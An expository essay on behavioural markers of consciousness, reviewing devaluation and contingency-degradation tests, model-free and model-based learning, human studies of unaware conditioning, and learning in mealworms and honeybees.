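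Long practice can abolish the effect. *Dopamine role in learning and action inference* replots data from a classic experiment in which rats earned either 120 or 360 rewards before the food lost its value. After 120 rewards, devaluation sharply reduced pressing at the start of the test. After 360, the devalued group began pressing at about the same rate as the control group, even though they no longer wanted the food.

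Whether an action becomes habitual depends on more than the number of rewards. Bouton's laboratory trained rats to press only during a 30-second tone, and their pressing was still goal-directed after about 1,054 pairings of press and pellet. Pressing became habitual when every tone brought at least one pellet, but not when only half of the tones did, even with the same total number of pairings. Bouton suggests that animals pay less attention to what they are doing once the reward is predictable.

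### Breaking the link between action and outcome

Devaluation changes only the value of an outcome, whereas contingency degradation changes only how much the outcome depends on the action. After a rat has learned to press for pellets, the experimenter also delivers pellets that do not depend on pressing. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes experiments in which rats then press less, although they like the food as much as before.

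Suppose a rat has a 0.05 chance of getting a pellet in any second in which it presses a lever, and no chance otherwise. Pressing raises its chance by 0.05 − 0 = 0.05. If the experimenter adds free pellets with a probability of 0.05 in every second without a press, the advantage of pressing falls to 0.05 − 0.05 = 0. A rat that tracks what its action causes then has no reason to keep pressing.

Unlike devaluation, this test lets the rat experience the new arrangement while the lever is available, so the rat may gradually learn that waiting is as rewarding as pressing, without representing any cause. A version with two actions is more convincing. If free pellets reduce pressing for pellets but not chain-pulling for sugar, the rat must be distinguishing the two outcomes and not merely adding up rewards. *Corticostriatal Intrusions*, a chapter on the brain circuits behind action, presents degradation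 and devaluation as parts of one test battery for rodents and people. But Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues write in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not* that most researchers rely on devaluation alone. The causal condition is therefore less well tested than the value condition.

### A worked example: stored and calculated values

Computer models of learning offer one way to understand the difference. Suppose a lever always gives an animal a pellet worth 10 to it, and a chain always gives it sugar worth 8. Then, away from the lever, the experimenter makes the animal ill after it eats pellets, which reduces their value to 0.

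A model-free agent stores one number for each action and adjusts it after each reward:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α[r − Q(a)]

Here Q(a) is the stored value of action a, r is the value of the reward that followed, and α is the learning rate. The rule has the same form as Rescorla and Wagner's, with an action in place of a stimulus. A model-based agent instead stores what each action leads to, and works out its value when it has to choose:

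V(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

P(o | a) is the probability that action a produces outcome o, U(o) is the current value of that outcome, and the sum runs over all possible outcomes.

| Agent | Lever | Chain | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either agent, before devaluation | 10 | 8 | Lever |
| Model-free, after devaluation | 10 (stored) | 8 (stored) | Lever |
| Model-based, after devaluation | 1 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 8 = 8 | Chain |

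The model-free agent still prefers the lever because it has not pressed the lever since the pellets lost their value. If presses still produced pellets, the agent would soon correct itself. With a learning rate of 0.1, the lever's stored value would fall from 10 to 9, 8.1 and then 7.29, so the agent would switch to the chain after three presses. A test with rewards could easily miss such a small difference.

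Animals seem to store something like the second agent's model. *Conceptual representations in goal-directed decision making* (Shea, Krug and Tobler, 2008) cites a 1929 experiment in which rats explored a maze without reward. Once they had found food in it, they went straight there on the next run, whereas rats that hadn't explored the maze earlier needed several trials. In later recordings, cells in a rat's hippocampus that normally fire at particular places fired in sequence along one route and then the other before the rat chose between them. Experiments on people provide similar evidence. In *Devaluation and sequential decisions*, participants who were less likely to choose the option leading to a devalued outcome also showed signs of model-based choice in a separate task.

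Equating model-free control with habit is more doubtful. The model-free agent in the table still compares values, though one is out of date. In a habit in the older sense, the stimulus triggers the response without any comparison. Watson and colleagues discuss a proposal that habits come from repetition alone, and that model-free and model-based calculations both belong to goal-directed control. For a test of consciousness, whether model-free control counts as habit matters less than the table's last row. An agent can pass a devaluation test with a record of what each action produces and an up-to-date value for each outcome, so simple artificial agents can pass it too.

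### Which animals have passed

Pennartz, Farisco and Evers (2019), in *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines*, find that most of the evidence on goal-directed action comes from mammals, mainly rodents, marmosets and humans. In a 2026 study, *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice could drink their fill of a flavored nutritional drink for 45 minutes before a test. After limited training, they pressed less for a flavor if they had just filled up on it than if they had filled up on a different one.

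The evidence for birds is more indirect. New Caledonian crows bend wire into hooks to reach food, and scrub jays hide food again, apparently to protect it from thieves. Pennartz and colleagues take such behavior as a strong sign of goals, but observing it is not a devaluation test. A crow might have learned the steps of toolmaking through a long history of rewards.

The most direct insect test used mealworms, the larvae of the beetle *Tenebrio molitor*. Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2024), in *Goal-directed behavior in Tenebrio molitor larvae*, trained 27 of them to enter one arm of a Y-shaped maze for a slice of apple. The next day, 20 still chose that arm on at least four of five trials, and the researchers divided these into two groups of ten. In a separate dish, one group ate apple and then got a drop of lemon, which mealworms find aversive. The other group ate wheat bran before the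 lemon, so that apple kept its value.

When the larvae returned to the maze, now without food, none of the apple-lemon group entered the old arm on the first trial, while all of the control group did. Over the whole test, the average rates of entry were 14.5 percent and 58 percent. The groups were small, but the first-trial difference was as large as possible, and it appeared before the larvae could learn from the empty maze. In a pilot experiment, devaluing one food did not put the larvae off another, so a general loss of appetite is an unlikely explanation.

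It is less certain that the larvae understood what their actions caused. They might have learned to associate the arm with apple, as Pavlov's dogs associated the bell with food, and been drawn to the arm until apple became unpleasant. Such a larva would have updated the value it gave apple without knowing that turning left leads to it. Dissegna and colleagues consider this unlikely because the two arms looked identical and the food came only at the end. They add that if the approach was Pavlovian, the result would be even more remarkable, because it would mean that even a Pavlovian response was under goal-directed control.

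That last step is hard to accept, because Pavlovian responses can be sensitive to devaluation without any knowledge of what an action causes. *What Is Learned in Pavlovian Conditioning in Crickets* reviews evidence that crickets' learned responses to a signal depend at first on the current value of the outcome, but become insensitive to it after extended training, much like a rat's lever pressing. The crickets did not have to earn the outcome, so they had no link between action and outcome to learn. A contingency degradation test on mealworms, with apple available whichever way they turned, would test more directly whether they had learned such a link.

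Honeybee experiments have a different problem. In one that Dissegna and colleagues describe, bees learned that an odor predicted fructose, and then drank fructose mixed with quinine, a bitter substance that makes them ill. Afterwards they extended their tongues less often to both the fructose and the odor. But extending the tongue had also led them to the quinine, so they could have learned to suppress the movement itself. In another attempt to devalue a reward, drinking quinine, lithium chloride or the plant toxin amygdalin did not make bees less responsive to a strong sugar solution, according to *Devaluation of sucrose 1 M*, a data figure covering 319 bees. If the sugar has not lost its value, an undiminished response to the odor is not evidence of habit.

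### From goals to feelings

Dickinson and Balleine bring in feeling, which nothing so far has required, to explain how an outcome gets its value as a goal. In their research, rats trained while hungry kept pressing for food pellets when full, unless they had already eaten the pellets on a full stomach. This suggests that hunger does not set the value of food directly. Illness could work in the same way. After a single pairing of food with nausea, rats pressed less only if they tasted the food again before the test.

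Dickinson and Balleine call this incentive learning. The rat has to taste the food in its new condition, and in their view it learns what the food is now worth from the pleasure or disgust it feels. A separate Pavlovian process lets signals of food affect behavior according to the animal's bodily state without that experience. Incentive learning also explains why feeding an animal one food until it is full devalues that food so effectively, because the last mouthfuls provide the experience. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a 2025 review, reports that people fed this way rate the food's pleasantness at zero and stop working for it.

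The philosopher Patrick Butlin argued in 2020 that these results are unusually good evidence of affective experience in rats, meaning experience that feels good or bad. After the illness, the rat is already disposed to find the food disgusting, but its lever pressing does not change until it tastes the food again. Butlin contrasts an apparently unconscious evaluation with an apparently conscious one that has similar content. Only the second reaches a sophisticated system for selecting actions. Dung (2022), in *Assessing tests of animal consciousness*, cites Butlin to support counting widespread and complex integration of information in a test's favor. Dung also gives more weight to tests in which an animal handles stimuli in two ways that match conscious and unconscious processing in people. Butlin's contrast roughly fits that pattern, though rats cannot report which evaluation they feel.

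Pennartz and colleagues have a different reason for linking goal-directed action to consciousness. They think consciousness gives an animal a multisensory survey of its surroundings and body, which supports complex decisions. A single stimulus can be enough to drive a reflex or habit. But an animal choosing among goals may have to consider the effort each requires, the obstacles in the way and what it needs most, and would benefit from having all of this in view at once.

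They nevertheless use goal-directed behavior and model-based learning as only one of six indicators. The others are brain anatomy and physiology, judgments about one's own perception, memory for particular events, susceptibility to illusions, and certain ways of handling space. They compare the combined result to the Glasgow Coma Scale, on which doctors add up several signs to assess an unresponsive patient. They also say that neither of the two conditions strictly requires consciousness, since an animal could represent what its action causes and what the outcome is worth without surveying its situation.

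### Could the revaluing happen without feeling?

The argument from incentive learning is the most specific of the three, and it depends on what happens when the rat tastes the food again. Disgust might be a feeling that the rat takes into account, or it might be an unfelt signal that lowers the food's stored value. A device whose only sensor for food quality was in its mouth would also have to taste the pellets before it changed its plans. The need for a second taste therefore shows that information about value reaches the planning system through contact with the food, but not that the contact must be felt.

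Theories of valence, the goodness or badness of an emotional state, differ on what such a signal would be. Carruthers, in *On Valence*, describes it as a common currency for intuitive decisions in people and other animals. One theory holds that valence is a command directed at an experience, such as "more of this!", so it requires an experience. Carruthers prefers the theory that valence represents how good or bad something is for the organism, which leaves open whether the representation has to be conscious to guide decisions. Some psychologists, including Kent Berridge and Piotr Winkielman, have argued from experiments on people that emotional reactions can influence behavior without being felt.

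Nieder (2022), in *In search for consciousness in animals*, argues more broadly that three proposed indicators of consciousness, goal-directed behavior, flexible behavior and susceptibility to illusions, can each occur without it. A combination of them may therefore not require consciousness either. As alternatives, Nieder proposes working memory, which keeps information active for use in a task, and voluntary attention.

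The complaint is stronger against any single indicator than against a set. As in medical diagnosis, several imperfect signs can make a conclusion more probable even if none proves it, provided that each is more common in conscious creatures and that they do not all fail for the same reason. Nieder's alternatives face a similar difficulty, since some researchers, as Nieder acknowledges, dispute whether working memory is always conscious. But the complaint does identify missing evidence. Dung requires that an argument from human behavior to animal consciousness use behavior that always depends on consciousness in people. If people could choose an action based on a reward's new value without being aware of the reward or its value, devaluation tests would be much weaker evidence of consciousness. Experiments on unaware instrumental learning come close to testing this, though learning which action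 is rewarded is simpler than revaluing its outcome.

### Habits in conscious creatures

Failing a devaluation test is poor evidence that an animal lacks experience. Failure suggests that the animal's action is controlled by habit, which leaves open what the animal experiences while acting. A human driver who means to stop at the dry cleaner's but drives to work out of habit may still have heard every word on the radio.

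A failure may have a cause other than a lack of goals. Watson and colleagues list several, including confusion, apathy and too few animals to detect a real difference. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, add that a weak devaluation can make goal-directed actions look like habits. Habits are also reversible. Bouton reports that an unexpected reward or a change of surroundings can make an overtrained rat sensitive to the outcome's value again. The rat therefore still knew what pressing produces, though a test only in the old surroundings would not have shown it.

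Behavior also doesn't divide neatly into two kinds. In rodents, disabling one part of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, makes actions habitual, while disabling a neighboring part makes habits goal-directed again. This supports the idea of two systems, but both can contribute to a single performance. Watson and colleagues cite mice that pressed the same lever for the same pellets habitually in one setting and for the sake of the outcome in another. They also describe a study in which about a third of people responded more for the valued food than for the other, and about two thirds responded nearly equally for both, yet the group average appeared goal-directed. The title of *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* refers to "five failures" to induce habits in people experimentally, one of which involved three days of training with snacks as the reward.

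This mixture would make it hard to use the test to mark a sharp boundary of consciousness. It is less of a problem for a positive marker, because an animal needs to show goal-directed control only some of the time. But researchers then have to report results for individual animals as well as averages. If three of ten animals changed their behavior completely and seven did not change at all, the average would show a partial change that no animal made.

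### Comparison with unlimited associative learning

Jablonka and Ginsburg wrote in 2025 that the abilities that make up UAL imply representations that guide goal-directed behavior in Dickinson and Balleine's sense. This links the two criteria, but they have different requirements. An animal could pass a devaluation test and still be far from showing UAL, because the test can use one lever and one familiar food, with no compound stimulus, time gap or chain of signals.

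It is less clear that the implication holds in the direction Jablonka and Ginsburg need. In their example of flexible revaluation, the bird could try an insect, find that it no longer stings, and quickly update a stored value. In a devaluation test, the animal must change its action before experiencing any bad result of it. Dissegna and colleagues likewise distinguish devaluation from reversal learning, in which an animal experiences the new consequences directly. The 2025 requirement that the same pattern can have different values in different conditions does not settle the question either, because an animal could store a separate value for each condition.

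UAL might also consist largely of learning about stimuli. In principle, an animal could learn everything that the bird learns about the stinging insects without knowing what its own actions produce. Jablonka and Ginsburg include learning about actions in their account, and they may be right that no evolved animal has one capacity without the other. If so, any species with the full set of UAL abilities should also pass both devaluation and contingency degradation tests, at least before long practice turns its actions into habits. If a species had those abilities but consistently failed the tests under fair conditions, UAL would not imply goal-directed control, although it could still be a marker of consciousness on other grounds.

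## People who learn about stimuli they do not notice

Animal experiments can show whether unlimited associative learning (UAL) and goal-directed control occur together, but not whether either comes with experience. Birch and colleagues therefore argue that evidence for a link between UAL and experience must come from humans, who can report what they experience. The basic method is to present a stimulus that the brain processes but the person does not experience, and then test what the person can still learn about it.

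### What the proposal predicts

Birch and colleagues predict that people can perform UAL on a stimulus when, and only when, they experience it. They suggest several ways to test this. In backward masking, a picture appears for a few hundredths of a second and a pattern immediately follows, so that people report seeing only the pattern. In inattentional blindness, people absorbed in one task fail to notice something in plain view. People with blindsight, caused by damage to the visual cortex, report seeing nothing in part of their visual field but guess better than chance about what is there. In these cases, UAL should fail for the unnoticed stimulus, while simpler learning may still occur.

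| Should be impossible without experience of the stimulus | May still be possible |
|---|---|
| Trace conditioning | Delay conditioning |
| Second-order conditioning with compound stimuli | First-order conditioning |
| Telling apart novel, compound stimuli | Telling apart simple stimuli |
| Quickly revising the value of a stimulus or action | Linking a stimulus or action with a reward |

A clear case of trace conditioning to a tone that a person did not experience would contradict the prediction. If delay conditioning also turned out to require experience, the prediction would still hold, because it allows simpler learning without experience but does not require it. But UAL would then look less special, since a limited form of learning would also require experience.

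Writing alone, Birch defends a weaker claim, the facilitation hypothesis. It holds that consciously perceiving a stimulus makes a cluster of mental abilities easier to apply to it, compared with perceiving the same stimulus unconsciously in an equally difficult task. Unconscious learning could then occur but be slower or less reliable. The hypothesis rules out both the view that experience makes no difference to thought and behavior and the view that it only helps people report what they perceive.

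The weaker claim, that experience only helps with trace conditioning, is easier to believe but supports a weaker inference about animals, because an animal might manage trace conditioning without it. Birch therefore proposes looking for a cluster of such abilities, since several that appear and disappear together are harder to explain away than one.

### How researchers measure awareness

A person can fail to notice a signal, or can notice it but not its relation to the outcome. For example, someone may hear every tone without realizing that a puff of air always follows. The UAL prediction concerns experience of the signal. Many of the best-known experiments instead measure awareness of the relation, which psychologists call contingency awareness, so they test the prediction only indirectly.

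Much of this research uses fear conditioning, in which a signal comes before something unpleasant, such as a mild shock. Researchers often measure learning by skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats in anticipation. In *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for unaware fear conditioning*, Mertens and Engelhard (2020) examined 41 studies that tried to hide the relation between signal and outcome. They found no convincing evidence that people learn this relation without being aware of it, and they identified at least one methodological problem in 39 of the studies. Better studies were less likely to conclude that unaware learning occurs, and the pattern of results suggested that some negative findings had gone unpublished.

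A weak test of awareness can create the appearance of unconscious learning. Suppose 100 people answer 20 questions about masked pictures. Fifty see nothing and guess correctly half the time, while the other 50 see the pictures faintly and answer correctly 60 percent of the time. If the researchers classify everyone with ten or fewer correct answers as unaware, that group will contain, on average, about 29 people who saw nothing and 12 who saw the pictures faintly. The "unaware" group may then appear to learn even if only those 12 do. With 200 questions and a cutoff of 100, the group would include, on average, fewer than one person who saw the pictures faintly.

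This is an instance of regression to the mean. People selected for a very low score on one unreliable measure tend to score closer to average on another. Mertens and Engelhard therefore recommend two independent measures of awareness, so that researchers can use the second to check the first.

They also describe more specific problems. A questionnaire at the end of an experiment may come after people have forgotten what they noticed. A question such as "Did you see a snake?" may miss someone who saw only a long, thin shape. The cutoff for awareness can matter a great deal. In a study by Schultz and Helmstetter, 8 of 10 people in the masking condition counted as unaware, based on how strongly they expected a shock after each picture. Only 4 did under a more lenient standard for awareness.

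Even the order of trials can reveal when a shock is coming. Researchers often avoid presenting the same kind of trial more than twice in a row, so a shock is certain after two safe trials. A person who has picked up this pattern can start to sweat without recognizing the next picture.

A stricter test that excludes everyone who guesses better than chance may exclude people who perceive the stimulus unconsciously, since people with blindsight also guess better than chance. But if researchers rely on what people say they saw, they may mistake a faint experience for no experience. Gottlieb mentions the view that blindsight itself is poor conscious vision that patients are too cautious to report. No behavioral test can avoid both errors without an assumption about which guesses come from experience.

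Whether unaware people appear to learn also depends on the measure. In *Fear conditioning of SCR but not the startle reflex requires conscious discrimination*, Sevenster, Beckers and Kindt (2014) repeated Schultz and Helmstetter's study. Skin conductance showed learning in the 16 people who reported the relation but not in the 18 who did not, whereas conditioning of the startle reflex did not depend on awareness. In *Fear learning and generalization in youth with early-stage transdiagnostic psychiatric symptoms* (2025), unaware participants learned less than aware ones but still distinguished threat from safety. The researchers could not tell whether these participants had learned implicitly or had trouble putting what they knew into words.

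### Learning across a time gap

The best-known evidence for a link between UAL and awareness comes from Robert Clark and Larry Squire's eyeblink experiments. In 1998 they had people watch a silent movie while two sounds played, only one of which came before a puff of air to the eye. Afterwards, a questionnaire tested whether people had noticed this. In delay conditioning, people learned to blink at the right sound whether or not they had noticed. In trace conditioning, where a gap of half a second to a second separates the sound from the puff, only those who had noticed learned. The groups were small, with seven aware and seven unaware people in the trace comparison. Damage around the hippocampus impairs trace conditioning, but patients with amnesia from such damage still learned normally in delay conditioning.

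People who notice the relation between the stimuli may differ in other ways from those who don't, so Clark and Squire next manipulated awareness. In *Human Eyeblink Classical Conditioning* (1999), two groups performed a demanding second task during trace or delay conditioning to keep them from noticing the relation. Two other groups heard an explanation of the relation before trace conditioning, and one of these also performed the second task. Unaware people again learned in the delay procedure but not in the trace procedure.

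Later experiments have mostly supported the link between awareness and trace conditioning but challenged the claim that delay conditioning doesn't require awareness. *Awareness is necessary for differential trace and delay eyeblink conditioning in humans* describes two experiments that used the same procedure as Clark and Squire's. In both, only people who had noticed the relation between the stimuli learned, whether they received trace or delay conditioning.

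*The role of contingency awareness in single-cue human eyeblink conditioning*, by Lovibond and colleagues, describes a much larger experiment, with 166 students. A cover story presented it as a study of hearing. On each tone trial, the students heard spoken letters at various volumes and then a tone, and had to say which letter matched the tone's volume. A puff of air came next, in a delay procedure for 82 students and in a trace procedure with a one-second gap for the other 84. Extra puffs without a tone, and trials on which nothing happened, helped hide the relation between tone and puff. On a later questionnaire, 114 students scored at least four on the five relevant questions and were counted as aware of the relation.

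The aware students learned better than the unaware ones, and the difference was similar for delay and trace conditioning. The 52 unaware students showed a slight tendency to blink at the tone, but it fell just short of statistical significance. This tendency weakened when the researchers also counted students with a score of three as aware, as one would expect if some of the students classed as unaware had partly understood. During the experiment, students pressed a button when they expected a puff. For 79 of them, the researchers could identify roughly when they became aware, and anticipatory blinks at the tone became more common after that point.

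In *I Think, Therefore Eyeblink* (2016), people had to respond to the stimuli in reaction-time tasks, which makes inattention to the signal a less likely explanation for such results. Many still did not notice that certain images predicted a puff of air, and they did not learn to blink at those images. When the experimenters explained the relation, both awareness and learning increased sharply.

Birch argues that a link between awareness and delay conditioning would not weaken the evidence that experience facilitates trace conditioning. That is true, but trace conditioning looked like a selective sign of experience because delay conditioning seemed not to require awareness in the same way. If people need awareness equally for both, the human evidence does not justify treating trace conditioning in an animal as a better sign of experience than delay conditioning.

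Droege, Schwob and Weiss (2021), in *Fishnition*, explain the original results differently. They think that attention to the movie kept people from both noticing the relation and learning it, and that most would have learned it without the distraction. They add that in insects, simple circuits could bridge the gap without consciousness by keeping a trace of the first signal active. On this account, the thing to explain is how a person can shut out the sounds and follow the movie. They therefore suggest that an animal would give better evidence of consciousness if it learned across a gap when free to attend but failed when busy with another task.

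Two other findings seem to show trace conditioning without consciousness. Gottlieb cites work by Anat Arzi and colleagues, who reported in 2012 that sleeping people learned in a trace procedure in which the outcome followed the signal on only some trials. But sleepers can have experiences, as dreams show, and may not remember them on waking. Droege and colleagues mention work by Tristan Bekinschtein and colleagues on successful trace conditioning in patients diagnosed as being in a vegetative state. Doctors make this diagnosis when a patient shows no signs of awareness, but some of these patients may have experiences they cannot express. Researchers therefore cannot tell from the conditioning alone whether unconscious patients learned or the diagnosis missed some conscious ones. In both cases, the argument depends heavily on reports of experience, which neither group could give during the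 learning.

### Gottlieb's argument about trace conditioning

Gottlieb argues against treating trace conditioning as a theory-neutral sign of consciousness. To connect a tone with a later puff of air, a person must attend to the tone and hold it in working memory, which makes the tone globally accessible. Gottlieb concludes that whether trace conditioning is evidence of experience depends on whether global access is, and then asks which theories of consciousness imply that it is.

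The answer depends on what counts as evidence. For Gottlieb, a fact is evidence for a claim only if the claim is highly probable given that fact and the two have an explanatory connection. A man who takes his wife's birth control pills will almost certainly not become pregnant, but taking the pills is not evidence of this because they are not the reason. Likewise, global access is evidence of experience only if one helps to explain the other.

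Global workspace theory meets this requirement because it holds that global access makes a perception conscious. The philosopher Jesse Prinz's closely related theory also meets it, since it holds that a perception becomes conscious when attention makes it available to working memory. Recurrent processing theory does not, because it holds that people consciously see something when later visual areas of the brain send signals back to earlier ones, whether or not the information reaches working memory.

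Most higher-order theories do not meet it either, because they require awareness of one's own mental state. Fruit flies have learned across gaps of up to 20 seconds, but some of these theories would still imply that flies have no experience, since there is no evidence that a fly can represent itself as the one who is seeing. Gottlieb allows that the version in which the brain only tags perceptions as reliable may fit better.

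This argument depends heavily on the demand for an explanatory connection. A supporter of recurrent processing theory could hold that, in practice, only consciously seen stimuli enter working memory. Trace conditioning would then make experience more probable without explaining it, and many people would call that evidence.

Human experiments might also establish the connection without any theory. If careful studies never found trace conditioning to a stimulus the person did not experience, that would be some evidence about other mammals, whose brains are much like ours. Gottlieb replies that the human evidence is shaky, which is fair given the disputes over awareness tests and sleep. But that is a reason to improve the experiments, and it does not show that their results would be uninformative without a theory.

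### Novel and compound stimuli

Few experiments have tested whether people learn about complex stimuli they do not consciously perceive. In *Fear Conditioning to Subliminal Fear Relevant and Non Fear Relevant Stimuli* (2014), Lipp, Kempnich and colleagues showed people pictures of snakes and wallabies. Half the participants received a shock after each snake, and the other half after each wallaby. To hide a picture, the researchers showed it to one eye and a colored pattern to the other, and switched the two every quarter of a second for six seconds.

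The 30 people in the analysis sweated more in response to the animal that came before shocks, even when the researchers hid the pictures. So did the 18 who said they had seen nothing but the pattern. But in a final test with 40 hidden pictures, these 18 were slightly better than chance at telling snakes from wallabies. Their average sensitivity score (d′) was 0.30, where zero is chance. Someone who answered "snake" to 56 percent of the snakes and 44 percent of the wallabies would score about the same. People who had noticed something averaged 1.95, which is equivalent to answering "snake" to about 84 percent of the snakes and 16 percent of the wallabies. Lipp and colleagues defend an unconscious effect by reporting that people who recognized the hidden animals better did not show more conditioning.

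A more serious limitation is that participants saw the pictures clearly in the first block of trials, so they already knew which animal meant a shock before any pictures were masked. The experiment may therefore show only that a hidden picture can trigger an existing fear. The pictures were also no longer novel by the masked trials. In an earlier review, Birch had counted at least some of them as novel and compound, and therefore thought that the study came close to showing some UAL features without awareness. Lipp and colleagues also point out that any subtle difference between the two sets of pictures might have been enough to trigger the response, so people's brains need not have recognized an animal.

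*Rapid Unconscious Acquisition of Conditioned Fear with Low-Spatial-Frequency but Emotionally Neutral Stimuli* (2023) also reports unconscious learning. Its images were not frightening, and they were blurred to keep coarse patterns of light and dark but remove fine detail. People learned within a few trials, and the learning faded quickly once the unpleasant outcome stopped. If the result holds up, it shows simple fear learning without conscious experience, which the UAL proposal allows.

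Ryan Scott and colleagues reported in 2018 that people could learn to associate a spoken name with a picture of a profession when they consciously perceived neither. This would challenge the UAL prediction more directly, since both stimuli were novel and compound. Birch objects that Scott and colleagues excluded people who heard the name, but perhaps not people who consciously heard a sound without recognizing it as a name. Palmer and Ramsey tested the McGurk effect, in which the sight of moving lips changes which speech sound a person hears. The effect disappeared when they kept the lips out of awareness, so the unseen information did not cross between the senses. Their experiment tested perception, not learning, so it does not directly contradict Scott and colleagues.

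Unlike these tasks, the one in *Contingency awareness shapes neural responses in fear conditioning* (Pavlov, Menger and colleagues, 2026) required people to learn that a combination of stimuli predicted something its parts did not. The 81 participants sat with their eyes closed. They heard the name of an animal or a piece of clothing, felt a vibration on one hand, and then heard either a neutral sound or a loud, unpleasant noise. In one version, the outcomes were as follows:

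| Word | Vibration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Animal | Left hand | Neutral sound |
| Animal | Right hand | Loud noise |
| Clothing | Left hand | Loud noise |
| Clothing | Right hand | Neutral sound |

Neither the word nor the hand predicts the noise by itself. As in negative patterning, adding up a value for each feature does not predict it either, because the two safe combinations together contain each of the four features once, and so do the two noisy ones, so both pairs must have the same total. The vibration also ended about 0.8 seconds before the sound, so the task combined compound learning with a time gap.

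In interviews afterwards, 50 people could describe the rule and 31 could not. Only the aware group's brain recordings showed learning, including a stronger anticipatory wave before the loud noise. Pavlov and colleagues conclude that fear conditioning, as measured in the cortex, cannot occur without awareness of the rule. That conclusion is too strong to rest on one group of 31 people, especially since the startle reflex can show learning that other measures miss. The aware group also showed signs of greater attention before the first loud noise, so attention may have produced both the awareness and the learning.

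The participants could hear the words and feel the vibrations throughout, so the experiment shows that experiencing the parts of a compound is not enough for learning what the compound means. It does not show whether experiencing the parts is necessary.

### Rewards and reversals

Results on instrumental learning, or learning which action brings a reward, also conflict. Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues reported in 2008 that people could use signals they did not consciously see to learn which response would be rewarded, and Birch mentions a second study with a similar result. But in their 2021 reply to critics, Birch and colleagues cite work by Lina Skora and colleagues as evidence that even simple instrumental learning requires conscious experience of the stimuli.

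Either result is compatible with the UAL proposal, which allows simple reward learning without experience but does not require it. If Pessiglione and colleagues are right, learning from rewards is poor evidence of consciousness by itself, and a test has to require more flexible learning. If Skora and colleagues are right, experience matters even for instrumental learning much simpler than UAL, at least in people. Neither study tested whether a person would revise an action after an unnoticed reward lost its value, which is the most important question for devaluation tests.

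Rapid reversal comes closer to flexible revaluation. In an experiment by Eoin Travers, Chris Frith and Nicholas Shea, people saw a pair of arrowheads pointing left or right, then indicated on which side of the screen a target appeared. On some trials, a mask kept the arrowheads from awareness. The arrowheads biased people toward responding in the direction they pointed, whether or not people saw them. But only people who consciously saw the arrowheads learned how they were related to the target's position, and only they adapted when the experimenters reversed the relation. Travers and colleagues also found no sign that people adjusted when unseen arrowheads became less reliable.

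This result fits the prediction well, because the unseen arrowheads clearly affected behavior but did not support flexible learning. However, each block lasted only 100 trials, and people might still learn unconsciously over thousands. Arrows also have a strong prior meaning, so a person must overcome an old habit to learn that a left-pointing arrow predicts a target on the right. Unseen symbols without such a meaning might be easier to learn about.

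### The whole package, and what it would show about animals

Nobody appears to have tested the full set of UAL features with stimuli that people do not experience. In 2019, Birch knew of no experiment that had demonstrated second-order conditioning with subliminal stimuli, even simple ones, and of none that had looked for it and failed to find it. Later studies have examined only one or two features at a time. Birch has also suggested that second-order conditioning alone may require experience, in which case a simpler test than UAL might be enough.

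A full test would use new compound stimuli, a time gap, a second signal that predicts the first, and a change in value, all with stimuli that people report not experiencing. The same people would have to succeed when the stimuli were visible, since otherwise failure with the hidden stimuli might mean only that the task was too hard. Researchers would also have to show that the brain had taken in the hidden stimuli. This is possible in principle, since *Implicit processing during inattentional blindness*, a meta-analysis of 59 experiments, found that people can process things they do not notice.

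A failure to learn from a masked stimulus would be hard to interpret. The mask may remove experience of the stimulus, but it may also weaken the signal that reaches the rest of the brain, and a weak signal could prevent learning by itself. The best comparison would keep the stimulus the same and divide trials by whether the person noticed it. Even then, attention or random variation in brain activity might affect both noticing and learning.

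If people failed every well-designed test, the result would support the claim that human UAL depends on experience, but it would not establish that UAL in other animals does too. People might be unable to bridge a time gap unconsciously because of how the human hippocampus and cortex work together, while an insect might bridge it unconsciously through a different mechanism. Evidence that people need awareness even for delay conditioning would make this problem worse, because anyone who applied that finding directly to animals would have to attribute experience to every creature capable of delay conditioning, however simple its nervous system.

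A success would be easier to interpret, but it would not refute everything Ginsburg and Jablonka claim. A person who performed UAL on an unseen picture would still be a conscious organism with all the hallmarks of consciousness, so it could still be true that only conscious organisms have UAL. But the argument for that claim would be weaker, because Birch and colleagues predict that people can perform UAL only on stimuli they experience, and they base this prediction on the idea that UAL uses the same mechanisms that produce experience.

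Birch proposes looking in animals for the same pattern of disruption that researchers find in people. Suppose a mask abolished trace conditioning, rapid reversal and learning across the senses in an animal, but left delay conditioning and learning within one sense intact. That would be better evidence than the abilities alone, because it would suggest that the animal, like a person, has two ways of processing the same stimulus. The comparison requires a secure human pattern, and the dispute over delay conditioning leaves part of that pattern in doubt. Researchers could still begin to develop masking procedures for animals such as bees.

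## Insects: evidence for the parts but not yet the whole

Even a firm link between UAL and experience in people would bear on insects only if some insects have UAL. Ginsburg and Jablonka think many do. Birch reports that in their 2019 book they attribute UAL, and with it consciousness, to "all vertebrates, many arthropods and some cephalopod molluscs". Arthropods include insects, spiders and crustaceans, and the honeybee is among the most intensively studied of them. Giurfa (2025), in *Cognitive neuroscience and miniature brains*, writes that the honeybee brain has about a million neurons in less than a cubic millimeter.

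Researchers train bees in two main ways. In one, free-flying bees choose among colored patterns and find sugar water at the right one. In the other, the experimenter holds a hungry bee in a small tube and touches its antennae with sugar water, which makes it extend its tongue. If an odor regularly comes just before the sugar water, the bee begins to extend its tongue at the odor alone. Untrained bees don't respond to odors this way, so the method partly meets UAL's novelty requirement, although a forager may have smelled something similar on a flower.

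### Learning about combinations

Giurfa, Schubert and colleagues (2002), in *Nonelemental visual learning in honeybees*, gave free-flying bees three problems. In the first, a yellow-and-violet checkerboard brought sugar, but plain yellow and plain violet did not. A bee could solve this by adding up the two colors. The second was negative patterning, in which each plain color brought sugar but the checkerboard did not. The third used four gratings that each combined a color with an orientation. For example, vertical stripes brought sugar in yellow but not in violet, and horizontal stripes did the reverse. This third problem has the same structure as the word-and-vibration task that Pavlov and colleagues gave to people.

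The bees solved all three problems, and adding up features cannot explain their success on the last two. The experiment could not show whether the bees treated each combination as a new whole or kept the separate features and added one extra cue for the combination. Giurfa reports that later experiments with odors favored the extra-cue explanation, the more modest of the two.

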